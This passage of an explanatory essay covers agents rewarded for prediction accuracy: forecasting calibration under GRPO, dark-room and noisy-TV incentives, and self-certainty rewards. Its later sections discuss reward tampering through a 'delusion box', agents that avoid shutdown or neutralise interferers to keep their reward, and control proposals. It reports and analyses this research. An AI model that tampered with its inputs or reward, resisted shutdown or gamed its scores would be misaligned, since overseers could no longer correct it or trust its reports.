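In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) had already found the problem in yes-or-no predictions. With the same log-loss reward, models trained with GRPO became highly overconfident, while models trained with PPO or RLOO were well calibrated. Bereket and Leskovec traced the difference to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards.

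Ye and colleagues tested this on forecasts of real events, many with several possible outcomes. They trained otherwise identical models with and without the division and scored them with Brier's original score, which ranges from 0 to 2 (lower is better). With a Brier reward, the final score was 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. With a log-loss reward, the scores were 0.779 and 0.687. The untrained model had scored 0.731, so training with the division made its forecasts worse.

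Unusable answers accounted for some of the gap under the Brier reward, but the division also significantly worsened the scores when Ye and colleagues compared only valid forecasts. The models picked the right outcome about equally often with or without the division, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

The fix is simply to keep the subtraction and leave out the division, as Chandak and colleagues and *Future-as-Label* also did.

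### Poor evidence and poor judgement

Ye and colleagues trained AlphaBet without the division. AlphaBet is a forecaster that searches a news archive, reads articles and runs calculations before it gives its probabilities. It can fall short of the best possible forecast by failing to find relevant articles (the information gap) or by drawing the wrong conclusion from those it found (the reporting gap). Ye and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper score, the total expected shortfall equals the sum of these two gaps.

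Suppose the rain forecaster could learn from a barometer reading in the archive whether the chance of rain is 90% or 50%. She doesn't look it up, so her evidence supports only 70%, but she says 80%. If she had looked it up, her best expected Brier score would have been 0.17. Missing the reading adds 0.04, and saying 80% instead of 70% adds (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01, so her expected score is 0.22.

Better searches and better judgement both raise the expected reward, so training can improve both from the eventual outcome alone, without measuring either gap. The proof assumes that the forecaster has no information about the outcome beyond what the archive contains on the forecast date.

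Ye and colleagues started with GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, and trained it on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, each with several forecast dates. They tested it on 230 later events:

| Forecaster | Brier score (0 to 2, lower is better) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.771 | 22.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.731 | 41.6% |
| AlphaBet, trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% |
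| AlphaBet, trained on several dates per event | 0.626 | 50.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high setting | 0.624 | 50.0% |

Before training, the model chose the right outcome almost twice as often as the equal-probability forecast, but its Brier score was only slightly better because its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

To find out which gap had narrowed, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the model found before and after training and gave them to several models that could not search. With the same reader, AlphaBet's articles improved the Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016 over the untrained model's. They also helped GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so AlphaBet had not merely learned to find articles that suited its own way of reading. Replacing the untrained reader with AlphaBet, while keeping the articles the same, improved the score by about 0.06.

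Roughly four fifths of the improvement in this test came from better probabilities. AlphaBet was also 0.035 better than the untrained model when both saw only the question. Much of what it learned therefore did not depend on reading the news. The test shows how much each gap narrowed but not how much of it remains, because nobody knows the best forecast the whole archive would support.

### Choosing which questions to answer

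A forecaster that can choose its questions can improve its score without improving its forecasts. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster that knows an event's true probability p still has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a 50% chance and 0.02 for a 2% chance. A mediocre forecaster that predicts only whether stable governments will survive the week might average 0.03, while an excellent one that predicts close elections might average 0.22.

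Which questions a forecaster should answer depends on how its scores are combined. If it wants the best average, it should answer only the easiest questions. If its reward is minus the sum of its Brier scores, it should answer none, because every answer lowers the reward. If each answer earns 0.25 minus its Brier score, it should answer as many easy questions as possible, since near-certain ones earn almost 0.25 each and a 50% question earns nothing. Reporting accuracy only on attempted questions has the same weakness, because a model could score 100% by answering only the one question it was sure of.

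Scoring against a baseline removes most of this incentive. Suppose the reward is the Brier score of a reference forecast r, such as a market price, minus the forecaster's own. For a forecast of x, the expected reward is

[p(1 − p) + (p − r)²] − [p(1 − p) + (p − x)²] = (p − r)² − (p − x)².

Scoring a forecaster against a reference forecast cancels out the irreducible part, p(1 − p). Honest forecasts still score best because the forecaster can't change the reference's score. The forecaster earns nothing on easy questions if the reference is right. If the true probability is 70% and the reference forecast is 50%, a forecaster who answers 70% earns 0.04 on average. Copying the reference earns 0, so a forecaster who declines to answer can fairly receive 0 too.

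Ye and colleagues report a log-loss version of this measure, called Information Alpha, which compares each forecast with the crowd's forecast on the same date. AlphaBet was 0.40 nats per forecast worse than the crowd, down from 0.73 before training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.36 worse. Ye and colleagues used the measure only for evaluation. During training, GRPO's group average has a similar effect, because it compares each forecast only with other forecasts for the same question.

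Without a suitable reference forecast, evaluators can estimate each question's difficulty from other forecasters' scores. Suppose one forecaster averages 0.04 on questions where others average 0.05, and a second averages 0.20 on questions where others average 0.24. The first has the lower, and therefore better, raw score, but the second beats the others by more, 0.04 against 0.01. ForecastBench adjusts its scores for difficulty to compare forecasters who answered different questions. These estimates require many forecasters to answer overlapping sets of questions. If only experts attempt a question, it will look easier than it is.

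A baseline also gives a forecaster an incentive to look for questions on which the baseline is poor. This is often good, because forecasts are most useful where they improve on what people already believe. But a forecaster could also earn reward by finding market prices that hadn't been updated since the morning's news. A benchmark can prevent this selection by setting the questions and requiring an answer to each, but that isn't possible for a system whose job includes deciding what to investigate.

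## Would an agent rewarded for accuracy look for surroundings that are easy to predict?

An agent that can move can improve its prediction score by going where less happens, much as a forecaster can by declining hard questions.

Suppose a robot predicts once a second whether a light will be on or off, and earns 1 point for each correct prediction. In one room, a fair coin toss determines whether the light is on, so the robot is right 50% of the time on average, whatever it predicts. In another room, the light is always off, and the robot is right every time. Over 1,000 seconds, it earns about 500 points in the first room and 1,000 in the second. Better forecasting can't raise its average score in the first room, but it can earn more by moving to the second.

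The walk may be worth a temporary loss. If it takes 20 seconds and the robot gets every prediction wrong on the way, it gives up about 10 points and then gains an extra half a point a second. The walk raises its total score if it has more than 40 seconds, including the walk. A robot that maximized only the reward for its next prediction would stay where it was.

Darkness itself earns nothing. If the light in a third room follows a complicated rhythm that the robot has already learned, the robot earns 1 point a second there too. But learning the rhythm costs mistakes, and a robot that knows the dark room has no reason to make them. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent would therefore choose the dark room over both the coin and the unlearned rhythm. (Covering its own camera would work just as well, as the next section discusses.)

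### The dark-room objection

Cognitive scientists met the same problem in predictive processing, the theory that the mind's core aim is to minimise the error in its predictions about what it will experience. In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) restate a long-standing objection that if this were true, people should want to sit in a dark, silent room, and they don't. Hunger doesn't explain why they leave. Sun and Firestone quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who points out that a person lying in the dark could predict the course of their hunger perfectly well, including their death from it.

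The best-known reply is in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012). Friston's free-energy principle holds that living things act to keep their surprise low. Surprise here is the log loss of the organism's own model on what it senses, so it depends on the organism as well as on the room.

Suppose an animal's inborn model gives darkness and silence a probability of 0.1% at any moment, and divides the rest equally among 100 ordinary sights and sounds of a meadow. In the meadow, the animal can't tell which of the 100 will come next, and its surprise is about 4.6 nats each time. A dark, silent room never changes, but the animal's surprise there is about 6.9 nats at every moment, so it does better to leave. Friston adds that some animals live in caves, and that evolution has given them models in which darkness is normal.

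The example works only if the animal's expectations change little with evidence. Suppose the animal updated its model by counting what it experienced, with its inborn expectations weighted as heavily as 1,000 moments of experience. After 9,000 moments in the dark, it would give darkness a probability of 90%, and its surprise would fall to about 0.1 nats. An animal that planned far enough ahead would therefore have a reason to stay in the dark.

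The information theorist Chris Thornton sees a dilemma in how surprise is defined. If it is relative to whatever model an agent has, almost any behaviour counts as reducing it. But if it depends only on how often each sensation has occurred, the agent should go to the least stimulating place it can find and stay there.

Sun and Firestone argue for the first half of the dilemma. They accept that a prediction such as "I don't linger in dark rooms" would get people out of the room, but doubt that it explains anything. The same method would explain dancing by saying that people predict they won't stay still. They compare this to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky objected that such an explanation is either false or so loose that it fits any behaviour.

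In reply, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) proposed in *Controlled Optimism* that the brain makes optimistic predictions, such as that blood sugar will be adequate, and holds some of them so confidently that it makes the body act to fulfil them instead of revising them. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) also replied, arguing in *Curious Inferences* that an agent minimising its error over the long term will explore, because what it learns now improves its later predictions.

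In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone imagine adding a drip and a thermostat to the room so that every bodily prediction comes true. They expect that people would still leave. If the optimistic predictions also cover seeing friends and going on hikes, they are just the person's desires relabelled as predictions. People also often work against their own predictions. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may leave their cash at home, whereas on this theory the prediction should push them to drink. Long-term learning doesn't easily explain why a terminally ill patient would finally take a dream trip, since they have little time left to use what they learn.

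Even some defenders of the free-energy principle dislike the appeal to optimism. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) points out that an agent that belongs in the dark would be just as "optimistic" in expecting to stay there, and returns to the original reply about models. Klein, in *What do predictive coders want?*, argues that the proposed solutions either conflict with the evidence or require too much computation.

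Friston's math is right that an agent with a fixed expectation of a busy world would have high prediction error in a dark room. Sun and Firestone object that the expectation then functions as a desire, and I see no good answer to this in the replies.

### Machines without built-in expectations

Machines have not evolved to expect a busy world. A network that starts from random parameters and learns all of them from data is close to Thornton's agent that only counts sensations, so it should seek out the dark room if it is rewarded for accuracy and can plan. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) makes a similar distinction between agents without preferences, which minimise free energy only by fitting their model to their surroundings, and agents with preferences, which also seek out the states they prefer. Pretrained language models do have strong expectations,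 learned from human text, but they adapt quickly to their context, so after a page of zeros they assign a high probability to another zero.

Thornton uses four imaginary camera robots at a football match to show how much an agent's behaviour depends on its model. Each robot sees a pink blob. One judges an image only by the image's statistics, finds the blob unsurprising and does nothing. Another finds untextured colour improbable and wanders the stadium until it comes across a tartan flag in a back room. A third understands football, recognises the blob as an elephant on the pitch and flees. Andy Clark, the philosopher in the conversation, replies that natural selection would eliminate the useless measures of surprise. With a real robot, the developers would have to do this.

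### Agents that seek familiar states

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) built agents of roughly this kind in *SMiRL* (surprise minimizing reinforcement learning) and found that many learned useful skills. The agent keeps a running model of the states it has seen during the current episode, and its reward for each new state is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that state.

In one version of Tetris, a model records how often each square of a small board has been full. If a square has been full 10% of the time, the agent gets a reward of −0.11 when it is empty and −2.30 when it is full. The agent's total reward is the sum over all the squares, so it does best by keeping the board looking as it usually does. Because new pieces keep falling, it can keep the board that way for long only by clearing rows.

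After training, the agent played Tetris almost perfectly and stopped losing, as did a comparison agent rewarded directly for not losing. In two shooting games, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid that started out sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge. Berseth and colleagues also tested two standard novelty-seeking methods, ICM and RND. In Tetris, those agents built increasingly varied piles of blocks and their scores worsened. They also made the humanoid jump off the cliff.

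Seeking familiarity produced skill because these worlds are unstable, meaning that disorder grows if the agent does nothing useful. Berseth and colleagues measured this by comparing the variety of states that each agent met (the estimated entropy) with the variety that a randomly acting agent met:

| Game | RND, novelty-seeking | SMiRL, surprise-minimising | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefendTheLine | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
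| Tetris | +1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| TakeCover | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| River Raid | −5.5 | +5.8 | +0.3 |
| Gravitar | +30.8 | −26.5 | +4.3 |
| Berzerk | +17.2 | −2.9 | +14.3 |

A negative sum indicates an unstable environment. In Tetris, random play already produces nearly as much variety as deliberate novelty-seeking, and it takes skill to produce less. In Berzerk, random play already produces fairly little variety, so an agent rewarded for familiar states has little to learn. Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games for this reason.

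The skills also depended on removing an easier option. According to the paper's appendix, agents in the shooting games learned to die as soon as possible, because death returned them to a familiar starting position, so the researchers made them invulnerable during training. In Tetris, agents stacked the pieces in a single tower to end the game early, until the researchers let the episode continue after each loss. No step in Tetris can earn more than zero, so ending the game also stopped the negative rewards. Dying early was these agents' equivalent of the dark room, and they learned to do it without being instructed to. The humanoid's skills were less fragile. With episodes of fixed length, it still learned to avoid falling from the cliff and from a pedestal, though the treadmill task became difficult.

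One variant comes close to testing Friston's reply. Berseth and colleagues preloaded the agent's memory with pictures of the Tetris board they wanted, such as one with a checkerboard pattern, and the agent arranged pieces to resemble it. Giving a humanoid eight recordings of walking helped it learn to walk with fewer falls. Inborn expectations can evidently steer a machine, but here people chose those expectations, much as they would choose a goal.

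SMiRL rewards familiarity, which is not quite the same as accuracy. A clock hand that moves through 60 positions is perfectly predictable to anyone who has just seen it, so an agent watching it could receive the maximum reward under a rule that counts correct predictions. SMiRL's model ignores the order of events and gives each position a probability of 1/60, for a reward of −4.1. Both rewards favour an unchanging room, though, so the experiments are good evidence about how prediction-seeking agents are drawn to quiet places and weaker evidence about what else such agents might do.

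### Choosing between calm and surprise

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues confirmed this passivity in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They put a surprise-minimising agent in a maze where nothing moves, and it learned to stand still. In a second world, where butterflies moved at random, the same kind of agent learned to catch them, because a caught butterfly no longer moves. A surprise-maximising agent reached the goal of the maze but left the butterflies alone.

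Their own agent chooses whether to minimise or maximise surprise before each episode. It favours whichever aim has produced the larger percentage change in the entropy of its experience, compared with an agent that acts at random. Suppose random behaviour gives an entropy of 10, minimising surprise gives 9 and maximising it gives 15. The changes are 10% and 50%, so the agent will mostly maximise surprise.

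This agent explored the maze, survived in Tetris, and caught more than half of the butterflies on a large map. On a small map, where even random movement catches most of them, it settled on maximising surprise and avoided the butterflies. In simplified versions of Freeway and Breakout, it did about as well as an agent trained on the game's score. In Space Invaders and Seaquest, the score depended little on how much variety the agent experienced, so neither maximising nor minimising surprise was a good guide. The method avoids the dark room by sometimes rewarding the agent for being surprised, so its reward is no longer a reward for accuracy.

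### The noisy TV

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, rewarding them for prediction error rather than accuracy. The agents never saw the game's score, yet the better of two main versions outscored random play in 75% of 48 Atari games. They also learned to avoid dying, because it sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

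If events are random, however, the error never goes away. In the coin room, even an agent with a perfect model keeps being rewarded for 0.69 nats of surprise per flip, while its reward in a room it could learn from shrinks as it learns. The standard example is a television that shows random pictures. Burda and colleagues tested one in a maze of nine rooms. Without the television, an agent rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while agents with an added curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added the television and an action that changed the channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents still came to reach the goal consistently after long enough training.

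*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) describes an agent that can't stop watching leaves move in a breeze. It proposes that the agent predict only those features of a scene that the agent can affect or that affect the agent. This solves the problem with the leaves, but *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that it fails if the agent holds the remote control for a TV that shows random pictures, because the pictures then depend on what the agent does.

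### Reward for learning

In 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for prediction error, but he soon suggested rewarding it for reducing that error instead. In his *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the agent stores everything it observes and earns reward whenever it finds a way to describe that history in fewer bits. He observes that a dark room and a screen of white noise are equally boring by this measure, because the room leaves nothing to learn and the noise contains no pattern that could be learned.

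The table compares the three rewards per prediction in the robot's three rooms, assuming that it already knows the dark room:

| Reward | Dark room | Coin room | Room with an unlearned rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.5 | Rises from 0.5 to 1 |
| Prediction error | 0 | 0.5 | Falls from 0.5 to 0 |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0 | Positive during learning, then 0 |

The robot goes to the rhythm only under the last reward, and even that reward does not keep it there. The error can fall by 0.5 at most, so the total progress available in that room is 0.5, however long the robot stays. An agent of this kind stops earning reward once it reaches the best attainable score, so it can go on earning only as long as it keeps finding new things it can learn.

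Progress in prediction is hard to measure. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) notes that an agent's prediction error rises when it watches a noisy TV and falls when it looks away. A crude measure that rewarded every fall in error without penalizing the rises would reward an agent for repeatedly looking at the TV and then away.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, tested several measures in a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half shows a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the other half shows a new random pattern at every visit. The agent moves around for 35,000 steps while a network learns to predict the patterns. These were the average errors on the learnable half at the end:

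| How the agent chose its moves | Error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Reward for prediction error | 7.11 |
| Reward for one-step progress | 2.94 |
| At random | 2.35 |
| Reward for error above an estimated noise floor | 1.86 |
| Reward for error above the true noise floor | 1.74 |

The agent with the first reward spent almost all its time among the random patterns. One-step progress, which compares the error on a pattern just before and just after the network trains on it, did worse than moving at random. Training on a random pattern lowers the error on that pattern but doesn't help predict the next one, so the agent can still earn some reward from noise.

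Bhaskara and Wang's own method trains a second network to estimate how much error will remain at each cell after all possible learning, and rewards the agent only for error above that estimate, known as reducible loss. Estimating how unpredictable a cell is was much easier than predicting its pattern, and after 400 steps the second network's estimate for the random cells was within 5% of the true value. By the end, the agent spent 71% of its time in the learnable half, compared with 43% for random movement. The grid is tiny and its noise is uniform, though. For natural text, researchers with far larger resources still disagree about how much error is irreducible.

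### Language models rewarded for their own certainty

A language model also helps create the surroundings it predicts, because each token it writes becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next one. Some researchers now train models to make those predictions more certain. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) gave models maths problems without the answers and used the model's own certainty as the only reward.

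Self-certainty is the average distance between the model's probabilities for the next token and an equal probability for every token. It has no maximum. With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 90% and 10% score 0.51, 99% and 1% score 1.61, and 99.9% and 0.1% score 2.76. The score rises by about 1.15 each time the smaller probability falls by a factor of ten, so a model can always increase its reward by becoming more confident, whether or not it is right.

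The training nevertheless helped. These are the results for a model with 3 billion parameters:

| Test | Before training | Reward for correct answers | Reward for self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| MATH500 (harder maths) | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| CRUXEval (predicting what code outputs) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 41.6% |

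*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar benefit from rewarding low entropy, and remarks that exploration methods usually reward the opposite.

A likely explanation is that models tend to be more confident when they are right. Suppose a model divides its answers to each problem 60–40 between two candidates, and the one it favours is correct on 70% of problems. The model is then right 54% of the time. If training for certainty makes it always give its favourite, it will be right 70% of the time without having learned any new mathematics. But it will also be fully certain of the 30% it gets wrong, and the reward can't correct those errors because it doesn't depend on the true answers. Some of the measured gain has a simpler explanation, since a smaller model went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, apparently largely because it stopped producing gibberish.

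*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) distinguishes rewards for certainty from rewards for agreement among several of a model's answers. Agreement has the same weakness, since the answers also agree when the model makes the same mistake every time.

A language model rewarded for certainty could learn to write something trivially predictable, such as a page of zeros, which would be its equivalent of a dark room. Zhao and colleagues penalized their model for moving too far from the original, which discourages this. When they trained on programming problems, they doubled the penalty, cut the size of the training steps to a third and stopped after 50 updates. The gains from such a short run are weak evidence about what a model would write after much longer training for certainty.

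## Could an agent reach full reward by controlling its own inputs, and would it then stop?

The robot in the coin room could get the maximum score, a point every second, without walking anywhere. If it put tape over its camera, it would see darkness whatever the light was doing, so its prediction of darkness would always be right, but it would stop learning anything about the light.

### The delusion box

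Ring and Orseau study this possibility in an idealised form. Their prediction-seeking agent can make each prediction as Solomonoff's predictor does, by weighing up the programs that still fit its observations. Its utility, u, is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The agent counts the next m steps equally and ignores everything later. To choose an action, it calculates

v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) v(hao), where v(h) = w u(h) + max v(ha).

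Here h is everything that has happened so far, a is an action, o is an observation that might follow, and ρ(o | ha) is the probability of that observation according to the remaining programs. The factor w is 1 for the next m steps and 0 after that. The agent considers each action, weights every observation that could follow by its probability, and assumes it will keep choosing the best action later. It then takes the action that leads to the most correct predictions.

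A fixed rule makes the agent's predictions, so the agent can increase its reward only by choosing actions that lead to observations the rule will predict correctly.

A delusion box is anything that lets the agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. With a box, each action has two parts. One part acts on the outside world, and the other is a small program that the box runs on the world's output. At first this program passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that always outputs 0.

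Suppose the true world has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and all possible worlds that contain a box have a combined weight of 2⁻²⁰. Each error at least halves the remaining weight, as with Solomonoff's predictor, so the agent could make about 100 errors before it learns the whole world. It should make only about 20 before it learns that there is a box. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent will first become convinced that the box exists. It will then immediately set the box to produce something predictable, because anything from the outside world might cause an error.

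They call this an argument rather than a theorem, and Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, notes that it is not a complete proof. One gap is that the agent could make far more than 20 errors without becoming convinced that a box exists. The worlds that contain a box disagree about almost everything else, so while the box is passing observations through, each error may eliminate many of them. The limit of about 20 errors does hold if the agent sets the box to output only zeros, because all the worlds with a box then correctly predict zeros.

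But the agent needs a reason to try the box. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough to be as sure of what the box does as their argument requires. An agent that only counts correct predictions has little reason to explore. Ring and Orseau also argue that a related agent, which only tries to survive, will stop exploring in some worlds. If the robot found the dark room first, it might never discover the tape.

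How much the agent gains from the box also depends on the world. In a world without chance, the agent would make only about 100 errors anyway, so the box prevents about 80 of them, less than 0.01% of a million predictions. An agent that already understood the world completely would gain nothing from the box. In the coin room, the box gains the robot half a point a second for as long as the robot runs.

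Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a simpler result that leaves aside how the agent discovers the box. (Wireheading means seizing control of one's own reward signal.) If some tampering action always yields the maximum reward of 1, and honest work never averages more than r, then tampering earns at least 1 − r more reward per step on average.

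Suppose the rain forecaster's reward is 1 minus her Brier score. On days with a 70% chance of rain, honest forecasts earn 0.79 on average, so she would gain 0.21 a day by controlling the rain gauge. That 0.21 is her irreducible loss, so becoming a better forecaster would not reduce the temptation to tamper. On a day when she could be certain of the weather, she would gain nothing by tampering.

Ring and Orseau argue that an agent whose reward is a number within each observation would also use the box. If it can earn 0.5 a step without the box, it uses the box once it is more than two thirds sure that the box exists. This agent can set the box to change only the reward and leave the rest of each observation intact, whereas the prediction-seeking agent has to replace the observations themselves and so can no longer see its environment.

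### The knowledge-seeking agent

Ring and Orseau also describe an agent with nearly the opposite aim. Its utility is −ρ(h), the negative of the prior probability of everything it has observed, and it counts only its utility m steps ahead. It therefore tries to reach a history that rules out as many possible worlds as it can.

A delusion box is of little use to this agent. The box's output is the same in every world that contains one, so using it cannot rule out any of those worlds or bring the remaining weight below 2⁻²⁰. Observing the outside world can bring that weight down to 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent will not use the box consistently, and that an agent of this kind may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence.

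*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that this conclusion fails if the box can produce random outputs. Each coin toss halves the probability of the agent's history, so 200 tosses would reduce it to about 2⁻²⁰⁰, far below the probability of any history the outside world offers. This is the noisy TV problem, with the agent producing the noise itself. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes a version of the agent that avoids this by valuing information gain, the amount by which observations shift its beliefs about which world it is in. If every candidate world gives heads a probability of 50%, the agent gets no reward for a toss because the result doesn't change those beliefs.

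The improved agent still has drawbacks. It may learn a great deal by taking apart a power station, and its utility function doesn't penalise doing so. The risk of being destroyed would make it more cautious, but only about its own safety. Hibbard also objects that its aim is too specialised for most of the purposes people build agents for. A company that wants to know whether a factory will open on time would get little from a system that prefers to investigate whatever it finds most informative.

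### Scoring the world instead of the camera

Hibbard's alternative is to calculate utility from the agent's model of the world instead of directly from its observations. He gives the example of his dogs, who are out of sight but who he believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares about how they are, not what he can see. If the robot worked this way, a prediction would count as correct only if the robot's model implied that the light had really been in the predicted state. The model would include the tape on the camera and the coin tosses, so the tape would no longer raise the score above 50%.

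Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference between the two designs with the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers its users pleasant delusions for life. An agent that maximises its reward signal would enter the machine, while an agent that values real states of the world would not. They also propose an agent that learns what to value from its rewards but may take an action only if the reward it expects to see matches the reward it expects the resulting state to deserve. This rule would exclude a plan to fix its sensor at 1, because the agent would expect to see 1 without believing that the state deserved it.

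These designs require a good model of the world and a way to specify what matters in it. Hibbard supports his design with two examples, not a general proof, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to set up the agent's beliefs robustly. An agent that learns its goal from rewards faces a further problem. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that when people signal success with a reward, the agent may conclude that the reward itself was the goal, and that no observation can refute this. In ordinary training, the light and the camera image always agree, so the robot's rewards fit "predict the light" and "predict the image" equally well.

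*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the inputs to a reward function from tampering with the function itself. Putting tape on the camera changes the inputs. If the robot instead reprogrammed the counter to add a point every second, it would change the function and could keep its camera uncovered. Hibbard argues that, under some usual assumptions, an agent would not change its own utility function, because it would judge the change by the function it already has. An agent that tampered with neither could still break the light, which would make the real world as predictable as the picture from the taped camera.

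### Why full reward might not bring rest

The robot with tape on its camera has a perfect record, but each future second is worth another point. It will lose those points if someone removes the tape or switches the robot off. Ring and Orseau model such threats by letting the environment rewrite the agent's code. In their example, the only possible replacement is a simple program that makes the box pass on the world's output unchanged, which leads to many errors. The agent keeps its full reward only while its code stays intact, so it behaves much like an agent that aims only to survive.

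Inside the box, however, the agent cannot see danger coming. It faces what Ring and Orseau call a "cruel dilemma", because it needs information about the world to live longer but makes prediction errors when it gathers that information.

For example, suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each second that someone will switch the robot off for good. Suppose also that the robot can prevent every shutdown by uncovering its camera for one second in ten, but gets half of those predictions wrong and so loses 5% of its points. With a horizon of 1,000 seconds, staying blind earns about 995 points on average and keeping watch earns 950. With a horizon of a million seconds, staying blind earns about 100,000 and keeping watch earns 950,000. Keeping watch earns more once the horizon exceeds roughly 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours.

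Besides keeping watch, an agent could guard its future reward by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, which Ring and Orseau suggest for their goal-seeking agent in a similar conflict. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an extreme case in which a highly capable agent neutralises everyone who could interfere, then gives itself the maximum reward for the rest of its lifetime. According to *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), keeping such control stable could plausibly require taking over all existing infrastructure. These scenarios need an agent with enormous abilities as well as a long horizon, so a robot that can only tape over its camera could do very little to protect its reward, even if it has the same incentive.

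In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives another reason why an agent might not stop after reaching its goal. A machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could not be completely certain, after making them, that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. It could use spare resources to check repeatedly, and acquire more resources for further checks, because each check would always have some value, though less than the one before.

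This argument applies to the prediction-seeking agent's future score, which it can never be certain of, but not to its past score. Its utility depends only on whether its observations matched its predictions, and it has a record of both, so the robot need not wonder whether it really saw darkness.

Suppose the robot could earn one point a second for the next million seconds, but has a 1% chance of losing them all. Its expected loss is 10,000 points. If each wall it builds cuts the remaining risk to a tenth, the first wall gains it 9,000 points, the second 900, the third 90 and the fourth 9. If it could build walls without losing any points, it would always have a reason to build another.

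### Costs, short horizons and guaranteed reward

Bostrom's argument assumes that the extra precautions have no relevant downside and that the agent has nothing better to do. If the robot had to uncover its camera to build each wall, and lost 100 points to prediction errors each time, it would stop after two walls. Such losses limit the precautions but don't remove the incentive to take them. With a billion seconds ahead of it instead of a million, the robot would build five walls.

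A short horizon removes the incentive more directly, as the robot with 1,000 seconds illustrates. Gradually discounting the future may not remove it. Bostrom points out that an agent that gives less weight to later gains also gives less weight to what it must later give up to obtain them, so expansion can remain worthwhile indefinitely.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter describe an idealised agent that maximises only the reward for its current episode, which it spends in a sealed room with a human operator. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn zero. The agent can affect the outside world only after it has received its last reward, so gaining power there can't increase its reward. They argue that the agent would remain unambitious even if it knew how to take over. The argument depends on the room actually being sealed and on the agent learning that its rewards end with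 the episode. The algorithm would also need far too much computation to run.

A short horizon does not prevent the original tampering. A robot with ten seconds left would still gain by putting tape on its camera, as long as this took less than five seconds.

Developers could also make tampering not worth the risk by guaranteeing nearly the full reward for good behaviour. The main example in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* is an AI that wants a high score. Developers promise it a high score after every task, plus a small bonus for doing the task well, unless they catch it undermining their control.

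A version for the rain forecaster would give her 0.99 for honest work, plus a hundredth of her usual reward. This raises her average reward for honest work on days with a 70% chance of rain from 0.79 to 0.998. If successful tampering earns 1 and getting caught earns 0, tampering used to have a higher expected reward than honest work whenever her chance of getting caught was below 21%. Now that chance must be below about 0.2%.

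The guarantee works only if the AI believes it. It also fails if the AI has other aims that take a lot of resources to satisfy, or if it is almost certain it can take control. Redwood Research accepts that the approach would not work for an AI vastly more powerful than humanity. An assured reward could also make an AI try less hard, which would be a serious drawback for a forecaster whose only incentive to improve was the remaining hundredth of the reward.

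Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests training a model to seek a high score on its current task, so that developers can later satisfy this motive by promising the maximum score whatever the model does. If the model believed the promise, this motive would give it no reason to prefer one action to another. It would not necessarily stop acting, because its other motives would then determine what it did. Redwood Research was still running experiments to test the idea when it published the proposal.

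### Tampering by trained models

Africa and Ting's experiments come closest to testing the delusion box in language models. They trained two models, with about 7 and 8 billion parameters, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles. After each answer, the model graded itself from 0 to 1. In one version of the training, this grade was the reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure of quality.

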